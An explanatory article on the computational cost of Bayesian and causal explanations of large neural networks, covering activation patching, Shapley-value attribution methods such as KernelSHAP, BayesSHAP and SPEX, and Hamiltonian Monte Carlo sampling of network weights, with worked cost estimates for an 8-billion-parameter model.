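# The computational cost of Bayesian and causal explanations of large models

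## What it costs to explain a model's output

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called parameters or weights, are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Anyone with the model file can read every weight, but will learn almost nothing from them about why the model gave a particular answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty as having all the low-level causal facts about a network, but not in a form that a person can understand.

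Feature attribution explains a model's output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. Bayesian methods attach probabilities to an explanation, so that a user can tell how certain it is. Causal methods look for factors that would have changed the output if they had been different. Both Bayesian and causal methods have a reputation for scaling poorly, meaning that the computation they require grows so fast with model size that nobody can use them on the largest models. But that computation has several parts, which grow at different rates and can be reduced in different ways. All of them depend on how much computation it takes to run the model once.

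### The price of one run

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the model from input to output is called a forward pass. It takes about two operations per parameter per token, because the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives this rule and a correction for attention, the mechanism by which the model combines information from different tokens. The correction grows with the length of the text.

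Many methods also need a backward pass, which computes gradients. These measure how much the output would change for a small change in each weight or intermediate value. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass does two of the same size, one to compute the gradient of the weights and one to carry the gradient back to the previous layer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, concludes from this that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* gives the same 2:1 ratio for most layers, rising to 3:1 when a network processes few inputs at a time.

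The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of a family of language models, has about 8 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. For a model of this size, a forward pass on a 1,000-token prompt takes roughly 2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. The attention correction would add only 2 or 3 percent, which is small enough to ignore. Meta got about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each chip while training the largest model of the family, 41% of the chip's theoretical maximum. At that speed the forward pass takes 0.04 seconds. Newer chips are faster, but they shorten all of these times by the same factor, so the comparisons between methods don't change.

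Memory is a separate constraint. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026) reports that the weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Meta's chips each had 80 gigabytes. A backward pass needs more memory because the computer has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass. *How To Scale Your Model* gives a rule of thumb of twenty numbers per token, per layer, per unit of the model's width, which comes to about 5 gigabytes for the example. A programmer can save memory by keeping fewer results and recomputing the rest, but this takes more time.

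| Illustrative example | |
|---|---|
| Model | 8 billion parameters, 1,024 attention heads |
| Prompt | 1,000 tokens |
| Forward pass | 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, 0.04 seconds |
| Backward pass | 3.2 × 10¹³ operations, 0.08 seconds |
| Memory for the weights | about 15 GB |
| Extra memory for a backward pass | about 5 GB |

### Why a posterior is expensive

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability for each possible value of something unknown before anyone looks at the data, and revises it with Bayes' rule:

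p(z | x) = p(z) × p(x | z) / p(x)

Here z is the unknown and x is the data. The left side is the posterior, the probability of each value of z given the data. On the right, p(z) is the prior and p(x | z) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if z were the true value. Computing the numerator for one candidate z is usually straightforward. The hard part is the denominator, the evidence p(x), which is the sum of the numerator over every possible z, or an integral if z is continuous.

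*Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives a small case in which the sum is already impractical to compute. Suppose n data points come from K clusters with unknown centres. The sum has one term for each way of assigning points to clusters, or Kⁿ terms. Two clusters and 100 points make about 1.3 × 10³⁰ terms. The chip in the example would need 100 million years to add them up, even if each term took a single operation.

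Statisticians usually avoid computing the sum in one of two ways. Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, takes a random walk through the possible values, arranged so that the share of time it spends at each one matches the posterior. Each step needs only the ratio of the posteriors at two candidate values, and the evidence cancels out of that ratio. With enough steps the samples are practically exact, but this can take a great many steps, and they have to run in order because each starts from the one before. Variational inference instead picks a family of simple distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. It tends to be faster, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the right answer and, as Blei and colleagues note, it generally underestimates the posterior's variance. Error bars based on it therefore tend to be too short, which makes an explanation look more certain than it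 is.

How bad all this gets depends on what z is, and "the uncertainty of an explanation" can refer to three quite different unknowns.

The estimate may be noisy. LIME, a popular attribution method, makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites evidence that LIME's ranking of features can change with the random alterations and the number of copies. Methods that estimate Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, are similarly noisy when they sample the combinations, though more forward passes reduce the noise.

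More forward passes don't reduce uncertainty in the weights. A second training run on the same data would have produced different weights, and perhaps a different explanation. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer, 2025) adds random noise to a model's weights and measures how far the explanation moves, first by recomputing it many times and then by a linear approximation from derivatives. The two methods agreed well for noise in the weights, but only the final layer was perturbed, which had 640 weights in the digit classifier. The linear approximation needs a derivative for every pair of score and weight. With 1,000 token scores and 8 billion weights, that is 8 × 10¹² derivatives, which take 16 terabytes to store. Because the researcher chooses the size of the noise, the result measures how sensitive the explanation is to the weights, not how uncertain the training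 data left them. Measuring that uncertainty requires a posterior over the weights, and each sample from it takes another 15 gigabytes.

Causal explanations add the third unknown, which is the causal graph: the diagram of what influences what.

### Observing and intervening

A causal graph has arrows running from causes to their direct effects, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The knob sets the gas level, the gas and the igniter produce the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. With the knob on high, the meat comes out well done. An intervention sets one variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. If somebody forces the flame to low, the meat comes out rare while the gas level stays high. An observer who merely saw a low flame would guess that the gas was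 low too.

Observation alone is a poor guide to the causal graph. If two variables rise and fall together, the correlation does not show which one drives the other. *Causal Inference* (2025) notes that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those needed for conclusions about association. The number of possible graphs also grows very quickly with the number of variables. If n variables are in a fixed order and arrows can run only from earlier ones to later ones, each of the n(n − 1)/2 possible arrows is either present or absent. This one ordering therefore allows 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 graphs, which is about 35 trillion for ten variables and more than 10⁵⁷ for twenty. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) calls exhaustive search intractable beyond modest sizes.

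Experiments make the problem much smaller. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to determine the causal relations among N variables, if each experiment can randomise any number of them at once and there are no hidden variables, selection effects or feedback loops. Randomising one variable at a time takes N − 1 experiments. For 1,024 variables, that is 11 experiments against 1,023. Each experiment also needs enough observations to measure the correlations reliably, so the total work depends on more than the number of experiments.

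Causal analysis is much easier inside a neural network, where the causal graph is already known. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the network's sequence of computations as that graph, with components such as attention heads between input and output. A researcher can also overwrite any activation, the number or vector that a component produces, and let the rest of the network run as usual. Geiger and colleagues contrast this with weather, brains and economies, whose variables nobody can measure or set with such precision. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) has an example small enough to follow by hand, in which changing a hidden value shows its effect on the output without any statistics. On one input to a tiny network, the hidden value is −0.34 and the output is −1.2,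 which stands for "false". Setting the hidden value to 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, which stands for "true".

For explanations of a model's internals, the compute required depends less on statistical inference than on the number of interventions, each of which takes another forward pass. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on a contrasting input. Testing every head in the example one by one takes 1,024 forward passes, or 41 seconds, plus one pass for the contrasting input. The total compute grows faster than the model does, because a larger model has more heads and each pass also takes more compute. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and 126 × 128 = 16,128 heads. The same sweep there takes about 16 times as many passes and 50 times as much compute per pass, or nine hours of chip time.

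Heads may also work together or substitute for one another, so that changing any one of them alone has no visible effect. Testing all pairs in the 8-billion-parameter model takes 523,776 passes, or nearly six hours. Testing all subsets takes 2¹⁰²⁴ passes, a number with 309 digits. Theories of actual causality, which concern what caused one particular event, have the same problem. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these theories can be applied only to toy-sized models, because they require checking counterfactual scenarios one by one. The paper's own method samples scenarios at random, which makes the problem manageable but reintroduces statistical error.

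### Total work and elapsed time

The 41-second sweep would take 0.04 seconds, plus some overhead, if each of 1,024 chips tested one head. The total work would still be 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, and someone would still have to pay for all of them. Splitting the work shortens the elapsed time, which is how long the computation runs by the clock. Latency is how long a user waits for an explanation after asking for it, including any time in a queue.

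The sweep can be spread across many chips efficiently because no intervention needs the result of another. In an MCMC walk through the model's weights, however, each step must wait for the previous one to finish. If each step needs one forward and one backward pass on the example prompt, a walk of 1,024 steps takes 123 seconds. Another thousand chips can run another thousand walks in parallel, which yields more samples but doesn't shorten any single walk. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction s of a computation has to run in sequence, adding chips can speed up the whole by at most a factor of 1/s, which is 20 when s is 5%.

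Chips can share the work within a single step by splitting the matrix multiplications, but the layers must still run in order, and the chips have to exchange results as they go. Meta kept this kind of splitting inside single servers, where the connections are fastest. Spreading separate batches of text over more machines was easier, and going from 8,192 chips to 16,384 lowered utilisation only from 43% to 41%. Steinhardt's *How Fast Can We Perform a Forward Pass?* estimates that a large cluster could produce one token from a model with 160 consecutive multiplications in about 0.7 milliseconds. By his formula, running the chips at a tenth of full utilisation cuts the time a hundredfold, until network delays become the limit, but raises the total chip time tenfold.

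Zoltowski, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Parallelizing MCMC Across the Sequence Length*, reduce the time MCMC takes by guessing the entire walk at once and then correcting all its steps in parallel, repeating until the guess stops changing. They obtained 100,000 samples from a two-dimensional distribution in 147 rounds. Every round recomputes every step, so the method does much more computation in total, and it has to hold the whole walk in memory. Even the most memory-efficient version would need about 15 terabytes for 1,000 steps through 8 billion weights.

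### NP-hardness and amortisation

Extra chips hardly help when the work grows exponentially. If each additional component doubles the work, doubling the number of chips lets a search handle only one more component in the same time. Many search problems of this sort are NP-hard, which means they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A simple example is subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some non-empty selection from a list of integers adds up to zero. A computer can easily check a proposed selection, but it may have to search through exponentially many to find one that works. No fast general algorithm for an NP-hard problem exists unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but nobody has proved or disproved it.

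NP-hardness describes how hard it is to find exact answers in the worst case. Particular instances can be easy, and some NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that get within a fixed factor of the best answer. So a proof that finding a certain kind of circuit (a subset of components said to produce a behaviour) is NP-hard does not establish how long the search will take in a particular language model.

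Amortisation means doing a large computation once, usually to train a second model, so that each later answer takes little computation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes this for Bayesian inference over causal models, where an exact answer would mean summing over exponentially many alternative explanations. A neural network learns to approximate the sum, so most of the computation happens during training, and the answers are quick but still approximate. AVICI, a system described in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*, does the same for causal graphs. It learns from simulated data and then predicts the graph behind a new data set in one forward pass.

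Training an explainer saves compute only if people want many explanations. Suppose that training takes as much compute as 10,000 of the 41-second sweeps, about 114 hours of chip time, and that the explainer then answers in a single forward pass. It saves compute after slightly more than 10,000 explanations, provided that nobody replaces the underlying model before then. For a researcher studying one strange output, running the sweep is more efficient. A company that wants to explain every answer while the user waits needs either the explainer or a thousand chips kept free for each user.

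## Putting error bars on feature attributions

Feature attribution methods remove parts of a prompt and run the model again to find which parts affected the output. These parts, or segments, can be tokens, sentences or whole documents. Segments may affect the output jointly, so these methods have to test many combinations, and each combination takes a forward pass. The researcher also has to turn each text output into a single number, commonly the probability that the model still gives to its original answer after some segments are removed.

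### LIME and Shapley values

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on copies of the prompt with randomly chosen segments blanked out. Each segment's coefficient in the formula is its score. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them in a method called SHAP, with the segments as players and the model's output as the payoff. Write N for the set of all n segments and v(S) for the output when only the segments in S remain. The score of segment i is then

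φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of segments in S. The second bracket is the change in output when segment i joins S. To see where the first bracket comes from, imagine putting the segments back into an empty prompt one at a time in random order. The fraction is the probability that exactly the segments in S are in place when i's turn comes, so φᵢ is the average change that i makes.

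*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the film review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A hypothetical sentiment model might output 0 when "never" and "fails" are both missing, −1 when only one is present and +1 when both are. Adding "never" first lowers the output by 1, and adding it second raises it by 2, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.5. The value for "fails" is the same. The two values add up to the total change of +1, as Shapley values always do, but they don't show that either word alone makes the review negative.

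The sum covers every subset, and each subset needs a run of the model. A prompt cut into 20 segments has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, which take about 11.7 hours at 0.04 seconds each. Each additional segment doubles the time, so 30 segments take more than 16 months.

### Sampling the subsets

In practice, nobody runs the model on every subset. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, samples subsets and fits a linear formula to the outputs, much as LIME does but with different weights. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains that, with the right weights, the solution to this regression is exactly the Shapley values. These weights favour very small and very large subsets. With 20 segments, a subset of one gets about 49,000 times the weight of a subset of ten.

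*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) shows that the variance of an unbiased version of the sampled estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so the typical random error falls as one over the square root of that number. Halving the interval around a score therefore takes four times as many runs. If an interval takes 1,000 runs (40 seconds), narrowing it to a tenth of its width takes 100,000 runs, or 67 minutes. *Improving KernelSHAP* suggests stopping when the largest standard deviation is a small share, say 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

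The number of runs depends on how much the output varies between subsets and how precise the scores have to be, not directly on the number of weights. A larger model needs more compute for each run, so the total compute grows only in proportion to the compute for one forward pass. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, 1,000 runs take about 34 minutes of chip time, and they can all run at once on different chips.

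The number of samples has to be a fixed count, though, not a percentage of the subsets. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes FeatureSHAP, a tool for explaining code-writing models that lets users set the percentage of subsets to sample. One percent of the subsets of 30 segments is still 10.7 million runs, which would take five days.

Studies of many prompts need many runs, even with a small sample for each prompt. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives affected the answers of five language models. With 200 subsets for each of 285 questions, the main experiment took 57,000 runs per model, and the follow-ups brought the total to about 1,425,000. Two hundred subsets are very few for estimating 100 scores, but they were enough to detect the strongest adjectives across all the questions, which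 is easier than explaining one answer precisely.

### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, turned the regression inside LIME and KernelSHAP into a Bayesian one, so that each score comes with an interval. The method begins with the same altered copies and the same model runs. Each copy is a list z of ones and zeros, for segments kept and removed, with an output y and a weight π(z). The method then assumes

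y = φ · z + ε, where ε is normal with mean 0 and variance σ² / π(z)

φ is the list of scores, and ε is the linear formula's error in approximating the model's output. The variance rule allows larger errors on copies with little weight. The prior for φ is a normal distribution centred on zero, and the prior for σ² is a standard one for variances, weak enough that the data soon outweigh it.

With these priors the posterior has an exact formula. If Z is the table of all the copies, Π the diagonal matrix of their weights and Y the list of outputs, then, for a given σ², φ has a normal posterior with

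centre φ̂ = V Zᵀ Π Y and covariance σ²V, where V = (Zᵀ Π Z + I)⁻¹

BayesLIME uses LIME's weights and BayesSHAP uses KernelSHAP's, and each score's posterior is centred on the value that the ordinary method would have given with the same weights. To get a 95% interval, the program draws many samples from the posterior and takes the range that holds the middle 95%. None of this needs another run of the model. The evidence, which makes most posteriors slow to compute, is no obstacle here because the only unknowns are the 20 scores and σ². Even with 1,000 segments, inverting the matrix takes on the order of a billion operations, compared with 16 trillion for one forward pass.

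The posterior also allows a forecast of the cost. After a first batch of S copies, the number of further copies needed is about

G = 4s² / ( π̄ × (W / 1.96)² ) − S

where s² is the average weighted squared miss so far, π̄ is the average weight, and 1.96 is the figure for 95% confidence. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in the derivation it is the distance from the centre to one end. Suppose 200 copies give s² = 0.01 and π̄ = 0.5, and the user wants W = 0.02. The formula gives 568 more runs, or 768 in all, which take 31 seconds. For W = 0.01 the total is 3,073 runs and about two minutes.

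The experiments used small models by present standards: random forests on two tables of personal data, a two-layer network for handwritten digits, and the VGG16 image classifier on photographs cut into 20 regions. The researchers computed 95% intervals from 100 altered copies and counted how often they contained the score from 10,000 copies. BayesLIME's intervals did so 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the data, and BayesSHAP's 87.9% to 98.4%. The forecasts of G also came close to the intervals the researchers then observed. For images of the digit 4, the number of extra copies ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision and up to 20,000 at tighter ones, so no single default suits every input.

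Some copies are more informative than others. In "focused sampling", the program generates many candidate copies, uses the posterior to find those whose outputs it can predict least well, and mostly runs the model on these. For photographs of French bulldogs, the explanations settled after a couple of hundred runs, compared with more than 1,000 with random sampling. The Bayesian versions with focused sampling were also 53% more stable on average when the input changed slightly. However, each batch of 50 has to wait for the previous one, so some of the work can no longer run in parallel.

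In a test with 31 people, the researchers hid the regions of a digit that each method ranked highest and asked which digit it was. Participants were wrong 30.7% of the time when BayesLIME's regions were hidden and 25.7% of the time when LIME's were, which suggests that BayesLIME picked somewhat more informative regions.

### What the interval leaves out

The coverage test compared each method with its own answer from a larger sample, so it shows only that the intervals account for sampling error. Slack and colleagues prove that with unlimited copies, the interval around each score shrinks to zero but the linear formula's errors remain. With enough runs, BayesSHAP would report +0.5 for "never" with near certainty, although the word's effect is −1 or +2 depending on its neighbour. The method estimates the size of these errors separately, but a user who looks only at the intervals will overlook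 that estimate.

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, ran a harder test on models that return a probability for each of several options, including one model that is available only over the internet and rounds its probabilities to two decimals. Such rounding can hide the effect of a word that shifts the probability by 0.003. For short inputs, they could compute each word's exact effect, and none of the methods they tested gave reliable intervals for it under rounding.

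Random text generation adds another source of noise, because the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares two remedies. Storing the first answer for each subset saves runs and keeps the scores adding up correctly, but it makes the model look less random than it is. Averaging repeated answers reduces the noise but requires more runs, and the scores may still fail to add up. The intervals also treat the model's weights as fixed. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), nobody has yet settled on a principled way to include training uncertainty in the scores.

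### Finding interactions in long prompts

A linear formula misses interactions such as the one between "never" and "fails" in "never fails", but adding every interaction takes a lot of computation. A prompt of 100 segments has about 75 million groups of five. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few groups matter.

It relies on the fact that any function of n removable segments is a sum of 2ⁿ terms, one for each group:

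v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

The term for group T changes sign depending on whether an odd or even number of its members remain in the prompt. Its size, F(T), measures how much the group matters. SPEX chooses its masks (the patterns of removed segments) so that these terms combine into 256 sums. If only about a hundred terms are large, many of the sums contain just one large term. The program then removes or restores chosen segments, which reverses the sign of such a sum or leaves it unchanged, depending on which segments belong to the group. The pattern of signs identifies the group through an error-correcting code, which works even if noise flips some signs. The program subtracts that term from the other sums, which leaves more of them with a single large term, and repeats the process.

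In the setting that needs the most compute, SPEX uses 21,504 runs for 20 segments and 43,008 for 1,000. At 0.04 seconds per run, these take about 14 and 29 minutes. SPEX fixes all the masks in advance, so every run can go to a different chip.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model, and on two question-answering tasks, DROP and HotpotQA, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama. They gave each method the same number of runs and used each method's explanation to predict the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. In the table, a score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and a negative score means they were worse than always guessing the average.

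| Task | Input length | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SHAP does poorly partly because Shapley values are meant to divide up one output, not to predict others. SPEX is the most accurate in every row, but on long inputs it leaves 29% to 45% of the variation unexplained. The interactions it finds can still help diagnose errors. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, was wrong 92.1% of the time on a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. SPEX found a harmful interaction between the two uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

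*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the tens of thousands of runs needed for one explanation by adding a second assumption, that when a large group matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. In film reviews and captioned images, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member from an important group were also important. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. It matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs, but the speedup was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

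Across four data sets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear formula. For the two question-answering tasks, the main text of the paper names 8-billion-parameter Llama models and the appendix a 3-billion-parameter one. The number of masks was between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n, which grows faster with the length of the prompt than SPEX's does. Applied to the 8-billion-parameter example, the largest settings of the two methods give these costs:

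| Segments | Every subset | SPEX | ProxySPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 runs, 11.7 hours | 21,504 runs, 14 minutes | 692 runs, 28 seconds |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ runs | 31,488 runs, 21 minutes | 5,315 runs, 3.5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ runs | 43,008 runs, 29 minutes | 79,726 runs, 53 minutes |

The last figure for ProxySPEX is an extrapolation, because its longest test inputs had 512 words. A user waiting for an answer would need many chips running in parallel, or a trained explainer such as FastSHAP or CXPlain.

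ProxySPEX reports the interactions in its trees, which may differ from the model's. ProxySHAP, introduced in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), can correct for this by estimating what the trees missed. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets. But the correction is estimated by sampling, and its variance grows with the size of the groups of segments. Increasing the number of segments from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the number of runs needed to keep the same bound on the variance by 1.5 for single segments, 10 for pairs and 100 for groups of three. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 segments. Without it, ProxySHAP works for more than 1,000 segments, but more runs no longer guarantee that the error goes to zero.

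### When many interactions matter

Some evidence suggests that language models rely on few interactions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) usually found 50 to 150 important ones per input. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the top 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the output closely on every masked version of an input. But checking every version is feasible only for short inputs, and a small percentage can still be a large number for longer ones. With 20 segments, 3% of the possible interactions is more than 31,000. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers have tried SPEX on only a handful of data sets.

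Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when many interactions matter. Even a small number of important interactions can make ProxySPEX fail. Its decision trees did badly in a simulation with ten important groups of five segments each, where none of the groups' subgroups mattered.

These methods can also need many terms to represent a simple rule. Suppose a model approves an application only if all ten required statements are in the prompt. This rule is a single interaction in the "AND" terms that *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* uses, but it becomes 1,024 terms of equal size in the sum that SPEX and ProxySPEX use. With 20 required statements, a random mask keeps all of them about once in a million tries, so 5,000 runs would almost certainly never produce an approval. The accuracy test would miss the problem because it also uses random masks, but removing the statements one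 at a time would reveal it in 20 runs.

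## Sampling the weights of a whole network

An explanation usually describes one trained network, but training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained small networks in pools of 100 that differed only in these choices. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the networks were all about 86% accurate. Yet for up to half of the test images, at least two networks of similar accuracy gave different answers. Even networks that gave the same answer often differed in which features mattered most. For tabular data, the starting weights had the largest effect on these differences, but for images no single source of randomness stood out as clearly.

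Fine-tuned language models vary in the same way. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) reports that copies of CamemBERT, a small French model, could have similar accuracy and classify a text identically but yield different explanations. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compares 200 fine-tuned copies at a time using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers to the input. This method uses no random sampling, so any differences in the explanations come from the weights. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a feature's score can change sign between two models with nearly the same accuracy.

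Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A bank that wants to know why its model refused a loan needs to explain that model, whose weights it knows exactly. But if a doctor wants to learn which symptoms predict a disease, the explanation has to still hold if the model were retrained.

### A distribution of explanations

Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, draw many networks from the posterior over weights and explain each one:

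W₁, …, W_S ~ p(W | D), R_s = R(x; W_s)

Here D is the training data, x is the input and R_s is the list of scores from network s. For each pixel, the method reports percentiles of the S scores. A pixel whose score is high even at the 5th percentile is important in nearly all the sampled networks, while one whose score is high only at the 95th is important in just a few.

Bykov and colleagues tested this on 10,000 images of handwritten digits on random photographic backgrounds, with 100 sampled explanations per image. The result depended heavily on how they obtained the samples. When the samples came from 100 separately trained networks, 99.99% of the positive score in the 5th-percentile map fell on the digit, against 94% for the average map. With a Laplace approximation to the posterior, the 5th-percentile figure was 78%, worse than the 85% for a single network.

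Explaining S sampled networks takes S times as much compute as explaining one. In the 8-billion-parameter example, an explanation that needs one forward and one backward pass takes 0.12 seconds, so 100 of them take 12 seconds. If each needs 1,000 forward passes, 100 take 67 minutes. Storing thirty copies of the weights at two bytes per number takes 480 GB, which would fill six chips with 80 GB of memory each. A large company could afford this, but obtaining the sampled networks is much harder.

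### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 chips

A plain random walk works badly with so many weights, because almost every sizeable random step leads to a worse network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses gradients to take long moves that stay among good networks. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape in which more probable weights lie lower. Let

f(w) = log p(D | w) + log p(w)

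This is the log of the posterior without the evidence, which HMC, like other forms of MCMC, doesn't need. To produce one sample, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a random momentum m, with one normally distributed number for each weight.
2. Repeat the "leapfrog" step many times, with a small step size Δ: m ← m + (Δ/2)∇f(w), then w ← w + Δm, then m ← m + (Δ/2)∇f(w) again.
3. Accept the new weights w′ and momentum m′ with probability min(1, exp[f(w′) − f(w) + ½‖m‖² − ½‖m′‖²]). Otherwise, keep the old weights.

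If the simulated motion were exact, it would conserve energy and the algorithm would accept every move. The third step corrects for the errors from simulating the motion in finite increments.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Their main image classifier was a version of ResNet-20, a standard design with about 270,000 weights, roughly a 30,000th of the 8-billion-parameter example. They set the length of each move to πα/2, where α is the prior's standard deviation. For a round, bell-shaped distribution, that length makes each sample independent of the last. With α² = 1/5 and a step size of Δ = 0.00001, each sample takes 70,248 leapfrog steps. Larger steps would have saved time, but raising Δ fiftyfold cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 12.5%.

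Every leapfrog step requires the gradient over the whole training set. The researchers gave each chip 80 of the 40,960 images and a full copy of the weights. Each chip computed the gradient for its own images, the chips added their results, and all of them took the same step. Using more chips can shorten each of the 70,248 steps, but the steps have to run in order because each gradient depends on the step before.

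One sample took about an hour, or 0.05 seconds per step. The researchers ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. At an hour per sample, each chain takes 12 days. The whole run needed as much computation as 60 million passes over the training data, compared with 500 for ordinary training. For a film-review classifier, each sample took 24,836 steps and 105 seconds.

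The table compares HMC with methods that need less computation on CIFAR-10. "Agreement" is the share of test images on which a method's top answer matches HMC's. HMC's own agreement figure compares one chain with the other two. SGLD is a sampler that takes noisy gradient steps on small batches of data.

| Method | Passes over the data | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
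|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60 million | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| One trained network | 500 | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| 50 trained networks | 25,000 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 800 | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 10,000 per chain | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |

HMC was the most accurate method on clean images, but only slightly better than SGLD, which used a tiny fraction of the compute. On corrupted images, HMC did no better than a single network. That could be a problem for feature attribution, which often runs the model on inputs with parts blanked out. Izmailov and colleagues didn't test explanations, so it is unclear whether HMC's predictions are less reliable on such inputs.

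It's also unclear whether the chains ran for long enough. A standard test compared the variation within each chain to the variation between chains. The two were about equal for 91% of the predicted probabilities, which is a good sign, but some individual weights failed the test badly. The samples may therefore be fairly reliable for attributions that depend only on the model's outputs, but may not be for explanations of particular neurons or weights.

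Full-dataset gradients are even less practical for large language models. Developers typically train these models on most of their text only about once, so one leapfrog step would take roughly as much compute as the original training run. A sample with 70,248 steps would take roughly the compute of 70,248 training runs.

### Sampling since 2021

Newer samplers avoid most of this computation by using small batches of data, skipping the acceptance step and starting each chain from a trained network. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling then takes about as long as the initial training, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times longer. They also recommend running many chains in parallel instead of one long one. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) used four parallel chains for an image model with 22 million weights.

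In Sommer and Rügamer's table of results, the largest network in which researchers sampled every weight is an image classifier with 73 million weights. The table also includes Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, of which researchers sampled only 218 million. This made the model better at telling unfamiliar text from familiar text, raising its score from 0.80 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its prediction loss on English got slightly worse, from 4.20 to 4.40.

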